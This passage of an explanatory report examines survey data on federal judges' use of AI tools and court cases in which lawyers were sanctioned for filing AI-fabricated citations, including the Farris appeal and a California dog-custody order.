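Ho and Martin want the judiciary to build a much more capable version, in which judges could compare the leading models under contracts that protect their data. They wrote mainly with federal judges in mind, but the argument applies at least as well to the San Diego judges who worried about their prompts. Switching off training on a personal account doesn't necessarily stop the AI company from keeping the conversations. If that company later appears before the same judge, it could have a record of how the judge thinks. Ho and Martin also fear that a vendor could show judges a tamer product than everyone else gets. A court that bans AI avoids these problems, but its judges will understand less about the tools that lawyers and litigants use in front of them.

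Cost is probably not the main obstacle. Stanford runs a similar service for nearly 40,000 people with one or two full-time engineers, some part-time help and model fees in the tens of thousands of dollars a month. Learned Hand costs far more per user, but it comes connected to a court's case files, which a general playground does not. Cost would matter more if a court trained a model from scratch. South Korea's Supreme Court has spent more than $7 million developing its own.

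Schwartz is more cautious about AI in real decisions, and would allow only tools that have been validated for the particular task and are confined to the record and the law properly before the court. This is because judges must decide on the evidence and arguments the parties present, and a general-purpose model may bring in facts from its training data that neither side has seen or had a chance to dispute. Schwartz's position is compatible with a playground for learning and comparison, which Ho and Martin would at first limit to public records. It is harder to reconcile with judges using ordinary chatbots on live cases, as some in San Diego apparently do.

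Even a perfectly secure court-run tool would not resolve concerns about judges' skills. In the 2026 survey, the most common top concern, chosen by a third of respondents, was over-reliance on AI at the expense of professional skills. The judges in the 13 interviews worried particularly that young lawyers may never get the practice that older ones had. Overall, 56% of survey respondents expected AI to help state courts, while 44% expected it to hurt them.

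A Los Angeles judge who spoke to CalMatters anonymously was more immediately concerned that courts would take the software's first analysis as a reference point and "get stuck" to it. Defenders of AI drafts can fairly reply that judges have always worked from drafts by law clerks and research attorneys, usually without telling the parties. But a judge can ask a research attorney what they left out and why, and usually knows from experience how far to trust them, although Schwartz has only a third of a research attorney's time.

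The best protection is probably for the judge to read the briefs and form a provisional view before opening the draft. That uses up much of the time the draft was supposed to save, and Schwartz has little more than two hours a year for each case.

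## What does the Northwestern survey show, and does it fit the panel's account?

Most of the federal judges who answered the Northwestern survey had used an AI tool in their work, though fewer than a quarter used one every week. This fits Surden's remark that over 60 percent of federal judges have used AI, as long as the judges who answered are similar to those who didn't. But the survey provides no evidence that heavy caseloads are leading judges to use AI, because the researchers did not ask about caseloads.

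Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. Four of the five authors work or study at Northwestern, and the fifth, Xavier Rodriguez, is a federal trial judge in Texas. The New York City Bar Association collaborated with them. The study came out on March 30, 2026, according to *Federal Judges Are Split on AI Use* (2026), an announcement by Paul, Weiss, a law firm whose associate helped lead the project. Surden spoke less than three weeks later.

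### How the researchers chose the judges

No official list of all federal judges exists, so the researchers built one from public directories and court websites. The list included 1,738 active judges as of August 2025: 630 district judges, 612 magistrate judges, 319 bankruptcy judges (who handle cases of people and companies that can't pay their debts) and 177 appeals judges. They left out Supreme Court justices and senior judges.

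The researchers then drew a stratified random sample, taking about 29% of each group, which gave them 502 judges in nearly the same proportions as the full list. They emailed the survey on December 2, 2025, saying it would take about five minutes, and closed it on December 19 after several reminders. They received 112 responses, a rate of 22.3%. Four of these were just emails from judges saying they didn't use AI in their work.

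In Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, Linna said that, to the team's knowledge, nobody had surveyed a random sample of federal judges about AI before. Random selection keeps researchers from asking only the judges they know, who may be unusually keen on technology, but keen judges may still be more likely to reply.

### What the judges reported

The survey listed 12 AI tools by name and asked how often each judge used them in judicial work. Of the 112 judges, 69 (61.6%) used at least one, and the other 38.4% used none. LawNext, a legal technology news site, reports that 5.4% used AI daily, 17% weekly, 19.6% monthly and 19.6% rarely. The study's figure of 22.4% for weekly or daily use represents 25 judges.

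| Tool | Judges who used it at all (of 112) | Judges who used it weekly or daily |
|---|---|---|
| Westlaw's AI research tools | 43 (38%) | 15 (13%) |
| ChatGPT | 32 (29%) | 5 (4%) |
| CoCounsel | 23 (21%) | 9 (8%) |
| Copilot | 17 (15%) | 3 (3%) |
| Gemini | 17 (15%) | 3 (3%) |
| Lexis AI tools | 9 (8%) | 2 (2%) |
| Claude | 1 (1%) | 0 |

Jaitley and colleagues describe this as a preference for legal-specific AI tools and suggest that judges trust vendors they already know. Access may matter just as much. One judge described the judiciary's approved AI tools as "basically nil" and used what was available through Westlaw. Another wanted to use the AI in Westlaw or Lexis but was not yet allowed to. A judge who uses an AI feature in a database the court already pays for may not have compared it with ChatGPT.

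Judges most often used AI for legal research, which 30.0% reported, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5%. Document work is slightly more common than research, at 31.8%, if it also includes summaries, timelines and analysis. Only two of the 110 judges who answered this question used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders, and three used it to edit them.

Two judges also ticked "make decisions", and five ticked "inform decisions". Thomsen (2026) highlighted these figures in the Bloomberg Law article *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*. The published comments don't show which decisions the two judges meant, and these could be anything from the outcome of a motion to the date of a hearing. The law firm Reed Smith concluded in its commentary on the survey, *Live from Judicial Orbit*, that judges understand the difference between a research assistant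 and a decision-maker. The drafting figures support that conclusion for most of those who answered.

Judges reported somewhat more AI use by their staff than by themselves, with 39.8% saying that others in chambers used it for legal research. Judges may not always know when their staff use it. One judge said that a law clerk had finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases the tool cited were fake.

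A third of the judges surveyed permitted AI use in chambers, 38% prohibited or discouraged it, and 24% had no official policy. These labels are a poor guide to what clerks are allowed to do. One judge who "permitted and encouraged" AI had a firm rule against using it to write orders, while another who "formally prohibited" it let clerks use Westlaw's AI for research, so the two chambers may work in much the same way.

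Only 42 of the 108 judges who answered the training question remembered their court administration offering any, and 31 of those 42 attended. The researchers see unmet demand for training. Linna and his co-author V.S. Subrahmanian run AI workshops for judges, so they have some stake in that conclusion, but several judges asked for training in their comments.

Forty-seven judges were optimistic about AI's potential for the judiciary, 45 were concerned and 16 were neutral. Optimists tended to mention saved time, especially on long transcripts. The worries were mostly about invented material and the loss of skills. One neutral judge had heard from a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who had never testified.

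### Differences between types of judge

Bankruptcy judges used AI most often and district judges least.

| | Bankruptcy | Magistrate | District |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges who answered | 31 | 32 | 43 |
| Response rate | 34% | 18% | 24% |
| Used AI weekly or daily | 32% | 22% | 14% |
| Never used a listed tool | 35% | 38% | 47% |
| Attended AI training | 37% | 40% | 17% |
| Formally prohibited AI in chambers | 7% | 27% | 26% |
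| Optimistic about AI | 40% | 47% | 40% |
| Concerned about AI | 50% | 30% | 48% |

(The study's section on limitations swaps the response rates for magistrate and district judges. The rates here match the numbers of judges who answered.)

Only six appeals judges responded. By subtraction, all six must have used at least one of the tools, but six people can't represent 177.

The other groups are small too. The 18-point gap in regular use between bankruptcy and district judges comes from ten people in one group and six in the other. Given sampling error, the real gap could be between about zero and 37 points. Oddly, bankruptcy judges were both the heaviest users and the most worried, although someone who uses a tool every week has more chances to see it go wrong.

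### Why half the judges said they don't use AI

On a later question about which tasks they used AI for, 56 of the 110 judges who answered (51%) chose "I don't use AI in my work". Yet only 38.4% had said they never used any of the listed tools. The difference comes from 15 judges who gave apparently contradictory answers. Seven of them had reported using a tool rarely, five monthly and three weekly.

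Jaitley and colleagues suggest that these judges either overlooked their earlier answer or used AI so little that they didn't count it. The second explanation fits the seven who rarely used AI, but not the three who used it weekly.

The wording probably also contributed. The question about tools named specific products, including AI features in Westlaw and Lexis, while the question about tasks said only "AI", which the researchers had deliberately left undefined. A judge who reads an AI summary in Westlaw may think of that as using Westlaw rather than AI. Others may have had a narrow idea of what counts as work. One commented that they used ChatGPT to understand the technology but not in their work, and another had asked Copilot for historical background before a talk by a foreign jurist.

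If the 15 are counted as non-users, the number of users falls from 69 to 54, or 48% of the 112, so whether "most" responding judges use AI depends on how the 15 are classified. The higher figure, 61.6%, is probably the better one, because people can answer a question about a named product more reliably than a question about "AI". But it includes some very light use, and it isn't the share of judges who use AI to decide cases.

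### How much could the missing judges change the result?

The authors give a margin of error of 9.0 points. This is the usual 95% margin for a question that splits people evenly, with a small reduction because 112 is a noticeable share of 1,738. The same calculation for the 61.6% is:

1.96 × √(0.616 × 0.384 ÷ 112) × √(1,626 ÷ 1,737) ≈ 0.087

That gives a range of about 53% to 70%, which accounts only for chance in sampling. It is calculated as if the researchers had picked just 112 judges at random and all of them had replied, but they picked 502 and 390 didn't answer.

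Nobody knows how many of those 390 used AI. If none did, the users in the sample would be the 69 who said so, or 13.7% of 502. If all of them did, there would be 459 users, or 91.4%. Without any assumptions about the missing judges, the survey can't narrow the range further. (For all 1,738 judges the range is a few points wider again, because the 502 are themselves a sample.)

Both extremes are very unlikely. The low one requires that none of the 390 judges who didn't reply had ever tried any of the 12 tools, when almost two-thirds of those who replied had. Interest in AI would have to predict perfectly who replied, and it didn't, since 43 judges who had never used the tools also replied. The high one requires all 390 to be users, including those who distrust AI and those with no access to approved tools. People also ignore surveys for reasons unrelated to the subject, such as a full inbox.

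A smaller bias is quite possible in either direction. Judges interested in AI may have been more willing to spend five minutes on the survey, which would make the 61.6% too high. But the survey arrived five months after Wingate and Neals withdrew their rulings, and the form required an email address. The researchers promised confidentiality, and only the Northwestern team could see who had said what, but a judge who was quietly using a chatbot still had some reason not to reply or not to mention it.

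More than half of the 502 judges used AI only if at least 183 of the missing judges (47%) did. If 40% to 80% of the missing judges used it, which seems a reasonable guess, then 45% to 76% of the sample did. So most federal judges had probably used one of these tools by the end of 2025.

The uneven response rates matter less. Bankruptcy judges make up 18% of the full list but 28% of the responses. Weighting each group by its share of the full list moves the overall figure only from 61.6% to about 63%, partly because all six appeals judges who responded used AI.

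Thomsen's Bloomberg Law story, like Surden's reported remark, applied the figure to federal judges in general. In July, Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026) gave it more precisely, as a share of the 112 judges surveyed.

No later survey of federal judges seems to have appeared by December 2026. The Northwestern figures are a year old, and the share of judges who have tried AI has probably risen since. Published reactions have focused more on training and trust than on the survey's methods. Liam O'Grady, a federal judge in Virginia until 2023, told Axios that colleagues had been fascinated by AI but had "pretty grave doubts about its reliability". Rodriguez, the judge who co-wrote the study, helped found a consortium that teaches judges about AI. The Northwestern team plans to expand its research.

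### How federal judges compare with state judges

The survey covered no state judges, so it can't confirm what Campos said about San Diego. The closest comparison is the Thomson Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of state courts. Its respondents mostly used public AI tools, while federal judges more often used legal-specific ones. About half of the state judges and law clerks used AI for legal research, compared with 30.0% of federal judges.

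These differences are uncertain because the state survey was small and the institute did not describe its respondents as a random sample. The institute also published its results in August 2026, eight months after the federal survey closed. The contrast in tools is more believable. A judge whose court doesn't pay for an AI research product can still use ChatGPT, and Jaitley and colleagues note that AI tools and funding vary widely among state courts.

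San Diego's judges and the federal judges both used CoCounsel, Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini. But only one of the 112 federal judges used Claude, and only rarely, while some of Campos's colleagues use it to check child support math.

This conflict is smaller than it looks. State courts handle child support, so federal judges have no such calculations to check. Campos also spoke four months after the federal survey closed. The survey's result of one user in 112 is compatible with a true share of up to about 5%, and if "some" meant two judges, that would be 1.5% of the San Diego bench.

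One federal judge in the survey closely resembles the colleagues Campos described, who tried AI and gave up. The judge let law clerks take part in a trial of CoCounsel, then agreed with them that the risks outweighed the benefits and banned AI for case research and decisions.

### Do crowded dockets drive adoption?

Campos told the panel that crushing caseloads were the driving factor behind AI use, according to the Daily Journal. Other judges have given similar reasons. The 13 early adopters in NCSC's interviews named efficiency as the main benefit of AI. The judge who told the Thomson Reuters Institute about losing a clerk for lack of funding has since filled the gap with AI tools that transcribe hearings and compare them with the law.

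These are good reasons to think that pressure leads some judges to AI, but it may not explain why some judges adopt AI and others don't. To find out, researchers would have to compare judges with heavy and light caseloads, and the Northwestern survey had no question that would allow that comparison.

Jaitley and colleagues statistically tested only one explanation for judges' AI use at work, which was their AI use at home. Judges who used AI more in their personal lives tended to use it more on the job. The association was moderate, with a Cramér's V of 0.355, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. The exact figure isn't very reliable because the 108 judges were spread over 25 combinations of answers, but the pattern is plausible. It suggests that familiarity with the technology plays a part, though workload could also.

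One judge mentioned in the comments having between 3,500 and 5,500 cases at any one time, a caseload so high that the judge probably handles bankruptcies or mass litigation. This judge was "somewhat concerned" about AI and said they were unlikely to catch invented cases in lawyers' briefs unless the other side pointed them out. A heavy caseload can evidently make a judge more wary of AI, because it leaves less time to check.

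State courts give another reason for doubt. LawNext's *U.S. State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises and Staffing Crises* (2025) reported that 48% of court professionals in the institute's 2025 survey did not have enough time to do their work. Yet only 17% of respondents said their court was using generative AI, so strain had not been enough to make most courts adopt it.

Even a survey that asked about caseload could miss the busiest judges, who may be the least likely to respond. If those judges also use AI the most, the people who would best support Campos's explanation are missing from the data.

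The Northwestern results are therefore compatible with Campos's explanation but add nothing to it. In December 2025, more than three-quarters of the responding federal judges used AI less than once a week, if at all, so it can't have reduced most of their workloads by much.

The researchers know which judges answered, and the federal courts publish weighted filings for each district, so they could check whether district judges in busier districts used AI more. With only 43 district judges, however, usage in the busier and less busy halves would have to differ by about 30 percentage points to stand out from chance. A convincing answer would need several times as many judges.

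## What happens to lawyers who submit fabricated citations?

Judges often only warn lawyers or fine them a few thousand dollars, although some lawyers have lost a client, a job or the right to appear in a particular court. The lawyer in the panel's main example, *United States v. Farris*, paid no fine. Saxena misnamed the case "United States v. Johnson-Ferris" and reported Campos as saying that the court "vacated the result". The judges did not vacate anything, because they had not yet decided the appeal.

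### An appeal drafted with CoCounsel

John C. Farris pleaded guilty in a federal court in Kentucky. The judge found that Farris had played a leading role in drug trafficking, which raised the recommended sentence, and Farris appealed that finding. Steven Howe, his court-appointed, publicly paid lawyer, filed two briefs in the appeal. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Kentucky, described how Howe wrote them in its opinion, *United States v. Farris* (2026). A member of Howe's staff uploaded documents from the trial court to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft of the opening brief, and Howe spent six hours adding to it. He prepared the reply brief the same way.

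The judges first became suspicious because Howe had filed the main brief under the file name "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that did not appear in the sources Howe cited. One supposedly came from the official commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines, and the others from two earlier Sixth Circuit decisions, *Washington* and *Anthony*. All three sources were real, but the judges couldn't find those words, or anything close to them, in any relevant authority.

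The briefs also misstated what the two decisions had held, which could have done more damage. Howe wrote that the court in *Washington* had reversed an increase like Farris's, but the court had upheld it. The court in *Anthony* did set aside an increase, but over a narrow question of counting, and the defendant had conceded directing other people. A judge who relied on the briefs would have wrongly believed that two defendants had won with Farris's argument.

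On February 23, 2026, the court ordered Howe to send a copy of every authority cited in the briefs and to explain who had written the briefs, whether AI had been used and how the briefs had been checked. Howe admitted the errors and took responsibility. He said he was unfamiliar with CoCounsel and had no disciplinary record in 40 years of practice.

On April 3, thirteen days before the Stanford panel, the judges refused to pay Howe for the appeal and removed him from the case. They sent the opinion to the Kentucky bar and to their own chief judge, who can start disciplinary proceedings. They also told the clerk to appoint a new lawyer, lock Howe's briefs and set new deadlines.

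Saxena's report is therefore right about the invented quotations and the new lawyer. "Vacated the result" may be a garbled account of the order to lock the briefs, and "Johnson-Ferris" is probably a mishearing of "John C. Farris". Farris's sentence did not change, but he had to wait longer to learn whether it would stand.

### Two other cases from spring 2026

Three weeks before *Farris*, the same court had imposed a much harsher penalty in a dispute over a fireworks show in Athens, Tennessee. Bush (2026) wrote for the court in *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn* that Glenn Whiting's lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, had filed briefs with over two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact, including citations to cases that did not exist. The judges asked Irion and Egli much the same questions as they asked Howe, but the two lawyers refused to answer. They called the court's order void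 because no judge had signed it, accused the court of harassment, and never said whether they had used AI.

The court fined them $15,000 each. It also ordered them to pay the other side's reasonable legal fees for all three appeals, plus double the court costs, and referred them for possible discipline. It awarded the fees and costs under a rule on frivolous appeals. Bush explained that an appeal can be frivolous because of the arguments a lawyer makes, even if better arguments might have won it. The rule doesn't allow fines, so the judges imposed those under a general power to punish abuse of the court, after finding that the lawyers had acted in bad faith.

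Bush gave four reasons for the severity. Irion and Egli had committed the misconduct while appealing earlier sanctions, both had records of dishonesty toward courts, they had defied the court's order, and their replies were insulting. The judges did not punish Whiting himself, because they had no evidence that he took part, but he lost his appeals.

Rudy Renfer, an assistant United States attorney in North Carolina, represented the Defense Department in a lawsuit over which medicines its health program covers. The plaintiff, Derence Fivehouse, noticed that Renfer's brief attributed invented quotations and holdings to real decisions.

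In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Magistrate Judge Robert Numbers of the Eastern District of North Carolina described how Renfer's explanation changed. Renfer first blamed a clerical error and said he had filed an unfinished draft by mistake. He did not mention AI then, or in the statement he read at a hearing on March 10. He admitted using it only when Numbers went through the false passages with him. Renfer said he had saved another document over his draft, panicked and used AI to catch up. Numbers did not believe this, because Renfer had filed the brief the next day, a week before it was due.

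Judge Numbers found that Renfer had acted knowingly, but imposed only a public reprimand. Renfer had already lost his job after 17 years in the office, a far greater loss than the usual fine, and Numbers thought Renfer's professional reputation was "in tatters". In the same order, Numbers urged courts to impose penalties harsher than reprimands.

### What makes a penalty heavier

Courts often give a lawyer's honesty afterwards as much weight as the original mistake. On the day of Renfer's hearing, the same North Carolina court let a public defender file a corrected document because she had reported her AI-invented cases on her own initiative. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, collected similar remarks from other courts. In February 2026 a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.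 In June another fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practice before it for six months, writing that an early disclosure and apology might have reduced the penalty.

In a Delaware case from November 2026, the judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for it anyway.

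Renfer's reprimand is harder to explain. He was much less candid than Howe, and Judge Numbers counted his position of trust against him. The judge had good reason to consider what Renfer had already suffered, but doing so makes the court's penalty depend partly on the lawyer's employer. A lawyer who practices alone can't be fired, and would probably have paid a fine for doing the same thing.

Judges also disagree about how strict to be. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a bankruptcy appeal in which the majority only reminded a lawyer to be careful. The dissenting judge, Hamilton, found "an astonishing number of erroneous and even hallucinated citations" in the brief and wanted sanctions.

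Damien Charlotin, a French researcher who tracks false citations, said in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that some lawyers who submit them still win because they were right on the merits. Numbers also thought Renfer's underlying legal arguments were valid.

### Where the figure of 1,000 comes from

Surden's count of at least 1,000 incidents probably comes from Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, which is not limited to lawyers or to federal courts. It lists court decisions from around the world in which a judge found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. In a few, AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Most entries concern people without lawyers, and a few concern expert witnesses or judges. Many of the cases ended in a warning or no penalty.

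The total has grown quickly. The 2025 figures below come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and the latest comes from *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), an ABA Journal profile of Charlotin.

| Date | Decisions in the database, worldwide |
|---|---|
| June 9, 2025 | 149 |
| December 16, 2025 | 690 |
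| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 |

A copy of the database from spring 2026, close to the date of the panel, had 1,352 entries, so "at least 1,000" was true of the whole database but not of lawyers in federal courts. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) counted 1,058 American entries at the start of June, about 720 from federal courts and 340 from state courts. Only about 40% of the American entries involved lawyers. If that share was the same in both systems, roughly 290 entries concerned lawyers in federal courts. Even in October, Vaquill AI counted only 587 American entries involving lawyers, in state and federal courts combined. Saxena, rather than Surden, may have narrowed the claim to lawyers in federal courts.

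These numbers are small next to the volume of litigation. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, which sells software to law firms, compared 955 American incidents with about 40 million cases filed since January 2023, or roughly one in 41,000. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many, "all things considered". But many lawsuits end without anyone writing a brief that cites a case, so the rate per brief must be higher. The database also leaves out false citations that nobody caught and those that a judge noticed but didn't write about.

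### Will specialized tools shrink the problem?

The latest counts give Yew's prediction some support. Charlotin had recorded 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the unfinished fourth when Robert's profile appeared on November 23. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

The decline may be smaller than it looks, because Charlotin often finds cases late. The quarterly counts add up to 1,390, so 944 of the 2,334 entries date from before 2026. The database had only 690 entries in mid-December 2025, so he must have added most of the other 254 later. Only 59 more cases would bring the third quarter level with the second. Courts also rule months after a brief is filed, as when Renfer filed his in December and Judge Numbers ruled on it in May.

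*Farris* complicates Yew's argument because CoCounsel is the kind of specialized tool she had in mind. Other cases have involved such tools too. Courts named the AI tool in 117 of the American lawyer entries that Vaquill AI counted, and in about 30 to 40 of these it was a product sold to lawyers. These counts don't show whether legal products are as risky as ChatGPT, which appeared in about 57, because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers write with each. Lawyers may also be more willing to name a respectable legal product than a free chatbot.

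The 17% to 33% error rate for legal research tools comes from a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which the judges in both *Farris* and *Fivehouse* cited. If a lawyer asks such a tool 12 questions for a brief, and each answer independently has a 17% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 1 − 0.83¹², or about 89%. If the error rate were a tenth of that 17%, the chance would still be about 19%. The tools have changed since Magesh and colleagues tested them, but Ho and Martin's 2026 report of 121 invented statutory provisions from a Westlaw tool suggests that serious errors persist. There seem to be no comparable error rates available for the products of late 2026.

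Specialized tools may also change the type of error. A tool that searches a database of real cases is less likely to invent one, but it can still misquote what it finds, as CoCounsel did for Howe. A federal appeals court remarked in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotes, according to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026). Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that misused real cases can pass an ordinary citation check, so Charlotin's counts could have fallen partly because fewer errors are detected.

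Lawyers may also check a specialized tool's work less carefully because they trust it more. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes how lawyers for the insurer State Farm cited nonexistent authorities in eight court papers. The lawyer who had used the AI wrongly believed that the platform was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations itself. Yew is probably right that wholly invented cases will become rarer, but there is much less reason to expect that misquoted and misdescribed cases will too.

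### Why lawyers go unpunished

Campos has never sanctioned a lawyer because she fears complaints, which are part of what she called a "cost-benefit analysis", according to the Daily Journal. She could report a lawyer to the State Bar, for example, but she did not want anyone to feel antagonized and "come after" her, and even an unfounded complaint would be troublesome.

She was speaking of sanctions in general, and lawyers at arraignments seldom file long briefs, so her record doesn't show how often California judges overlook fabricated citations. But other judges have the same incentive to avoid sanctions, which mostly benefit future courts and litigants, while the judge who imposes them has to deal with any backlash. Irion and Egli, for example, accused the Sixth Circuit's clerk of deciding cases behind the judges' backs and took their objection to the Supreme Court, which turned them down.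 Federal appeals judges have life tenure and several law clerks to help them deal with such disputes, whereas Campos has to stand for election and may have 130 cases to hear the next day.

Sanctioning a lawyer also takes time, because the judge has to check the citations, give the lawyer notice, consider the reply, perhaps hold a hearing and then write an order. If that takes five hours, which is only a guess, it is as much time as Schwartz can spend on two ordinary civil cases in a year.

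Some California trial judges sanction lawyers anyway. One in San Francisco imposed $6,000 in sanctions on a law firm's attorneys for what the judge called "the worst example of misconduct by a lawyer" they could remember from their time on the bench. An appeals court upheld the penalty in June 2026, according to California Courts Newsroom's *'Worst Example of Misconduct'* (2026), and the state Supreme Court declined to review it in September. Such rulings should reassure judges that a justified sanction will survive an appeal, but they don't prevent a complaint.

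Most American lawyers in Charlotin's database seem to have avoided a financial penalty. Vaquill AI found an amount above $1 in 158 of the 587 entries, or 27%. The median was $3,000, and the largest was about $110,000, in an Oregon case. Some courts may have set an amount later, but many only issued a warning. Only 116 entries, or 20%, recorded a professional sanction.

Other lawyers go unpunished because nobody notices the fabricated citations. In a California dispute over custody of a dog, even the judge missed them. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes Oliver Roberts's proposal to require courts to report AI-related sanctions to a central office. This would improve the data on punishment, but a judge who followed Campos's approach would have no sanctions to report.

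### Who pays for the checking

The cost of AI errors was one of the questions on the panel's programme. The opponent or the court usually has to deal with these errors first. In *Whiting*, the city alerted the judges in a footnote to its brief, and they then had to check every citation themselves. They made Irion and Egli repay the city. In *Farris*, the judges found the errors on their own. The public did not have to pay Howe's fee, but it has to pay a second lawyer to write the briefs again.

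When a lawyer submits fabricated citations, the opposing side can't count on recovering its legal costs. In September 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 in *Noland* for briefs full of invented quotations. It awarded the other side nothing, partly because that side's lawyers had not alerted the court, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* concludes that checking an opponent's citations is now a professional obligation. A client may therefore have to pay a lawyer to check the other side's citations, and will recover the cost only if the lawyer finds an error, reports it and persuades the judge to order payment.

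People without lawyers are worse off, because they may not know how to check citations. In a Connecticut case in Charlotin's database, a lawyer cited three invented cases against a self-represented opponent. The judge noted that no adversary was able to catch the fabrications, and fined the lawyer $500.

Lawyer Ex Machina also mentions Shay Elbaum's proposal to require anyone who cites an unpublished case to attach a copy. That would put more of the burden on the person who files the brief. It would expose invented cases immediately, but someone would still have to read the copies to find misstated holdings like those in *Farris*.

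Self-represented litigants submitted most of the fabricated citations that American courts have identified, 885 of the 1,492 entries in Vaquill AI's count. They have no license to lose, so a judge can only warn them, make them pay or penalize their case. For a long time, California's appeals courts only warned them. *No AI sanctions here* (2025) describes a 2025 decision in which the court called fictitious citations "serious and sanctionable" but imposed no sanctions. In March 2026, the California Court of Appeal (2026) published an opinion that extended the warning in *Noland* to people without lawyers. The court also didn't sanction Panas, a self-represented party in the 2026 case who had admitted writing his brief with AI.

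On August 27, 2026, another panel of the court went further in *Varma v. The Bank of New York Mellon*, ordering a husband and wife who had no lawyer to pay the other side's reasonable legal fees for the appeal. They had admitted the false citations and apologized, but they contradicted themselves, which damaged their credibility, according to *Appeal Sanctions*. The ruling is unpublished, so other California courts generally can't treat it as precedent.

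California Courts Newsroom's *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026) reports that the appeals judges left the amount of the sanctions to the trial court. It could easily exceed what most lawyers pay. If the bank's lawyers spent 40 hours on the appeal at $400 an hour, the couple would owe $16,000, more than five times the median for lawyers.

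## What happens when a judge relies on a false citation?

An appeals court may throw out the ruling, or it may let the ruling stand because the losing side should have caught the mistake sooner. Another judge may take over the case, but formal discipline of the original judge seems very rare.

Yvonne Campos's example at Stanford was *In re Domestic Partnership of Campos and Munoz*, a California appeal about a dog. (The Campos in the title is a party, Joan Pablo Torres Campos, not the panelist.) According to Saxena, Yvonne Campos said that the appeals court had reprimanded a trial judge for signing an order without checking its citations, and that the case put judges on notice that approving AI-generated work unchecked is grounds for discipline. The court found that the order relied on cases that don't exist, and it told judges to check citations. But it upheld the order and penalized only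 a lawyer, and its opinion doesn't mention disciplining judges.

### How two false citations got into a court order

Torres and Leslie Munoz ended their domestic partnership in San Diego in July 2022, with a judgment that did not mention pets. Two years later, Torres asked the family court for shared custody of a dog named Kyra. The State Bar of California's training materials, *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*, reprint the opinion, which describes what happened after that request.

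Munoz's cousin Roxanne Bonar, a lawyer who represented her for free, refused the request in a letter to Torres's lawyer. The letter relied on two decisions, *Marriage of Twigg* from 1984 and *Marriage of Teegarden* from 1995, which supposedly stressed the well-being and stability of the people in a custody dispute. *Twigg* does not exist, and the volume and page number Bonar gave for it belong to a criminal case. The real *Teegarden* dates from 1986 and concerns financial support for a disabled husband.

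Munoz then cited *Twigg* in a declaration to the court. Torres filed a reply disputing her account of the facts but not the citation.

With both sides' agreement, court commissioner Lizbet Munoz (who shares a surname with one of the parties) heard the dispute as a temporary judge on September 19, 2024. She granted no visits and told the lawyer for Torres, the losing side, to write up the ruling as a formal order. The lawyer included both false citations in her draft, and the commissioner approved it as matching the oral ruling.

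No transcript of the hearing exists, so it is unclear whether the commissioner mentioned either case aloud. *Teegarden* was in Bonar's letter but apparently not in Munoz's declaration, so Torres's lawyer may have copied that citation from the letter.

Torres appealed, but the appeals court dismissed his case in August 2025 because he had not filed an opening brief. He did not point out that the cases were invented until his second attempt to revive the appeal. Bonar called this accusation "baseless" and supplied two more citations and an exact date for *Twigg*, all of them false. She later admitted that *Twigg* did not exist. It had come from a Reddit article by a blogger and animal rescuer. A friend had sent the article to Munoz, and the family had discussed it over dinner. Bonar conceded that the extra details may have come from AI tools. She also said she had assumed someone had already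 vetted the citations, because they were in the trial court's official record.

James Mixon, a managing attorney at another division of the California Court of Appeal, calls this "citation laundering". In *Citation Laundering* (2026), he describes how each person trusts a false citation because it has already appeared in a more official document. By the time Bonar defended *Twigg* on appeal, it had appeared in a blog, a declaration and a signed court order, and nobody had tried to read it.

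### Why the order survived

In the appeals court's opinion of March 5, 2026, Justice Martin Buchanan had "no difficulty" concluding that a court abuses its discretion if it relies in material part on fictional cases. He added that the commissioner might have reached the same result under real law, but the invented cases may have affected how much weight the commissioner gave to the parties' well-being and stability.

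An error like this would normally be a good reason to reverse. Buchanan upheld the order because Torres had forfeited the right to raise the error by not objecting in time. Torres's own lawyer had drafted the order, had a duty to check what she put in it, and could have had the mistake fixed before the commissioner signed. The court fined Bonar $5,000, more than it had fined lawyers in similar cases, because she had defended the false case and still hadn't fully explained where the extra details came from.

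The forfeiture rule is sensible because without it, a lawyer who noticed a false citation could keep quiet, wait for the result and use the mistake to get a second hearing. Nothing suggests that Torres's lawyer did this, but under the rule Torres still lost his best argument because of his lawyer's oversight, and an order that cites only fictional cases remains in force. The judges could have excused the forfeiture but declined because they thought doing so would also excuse the lawyer.

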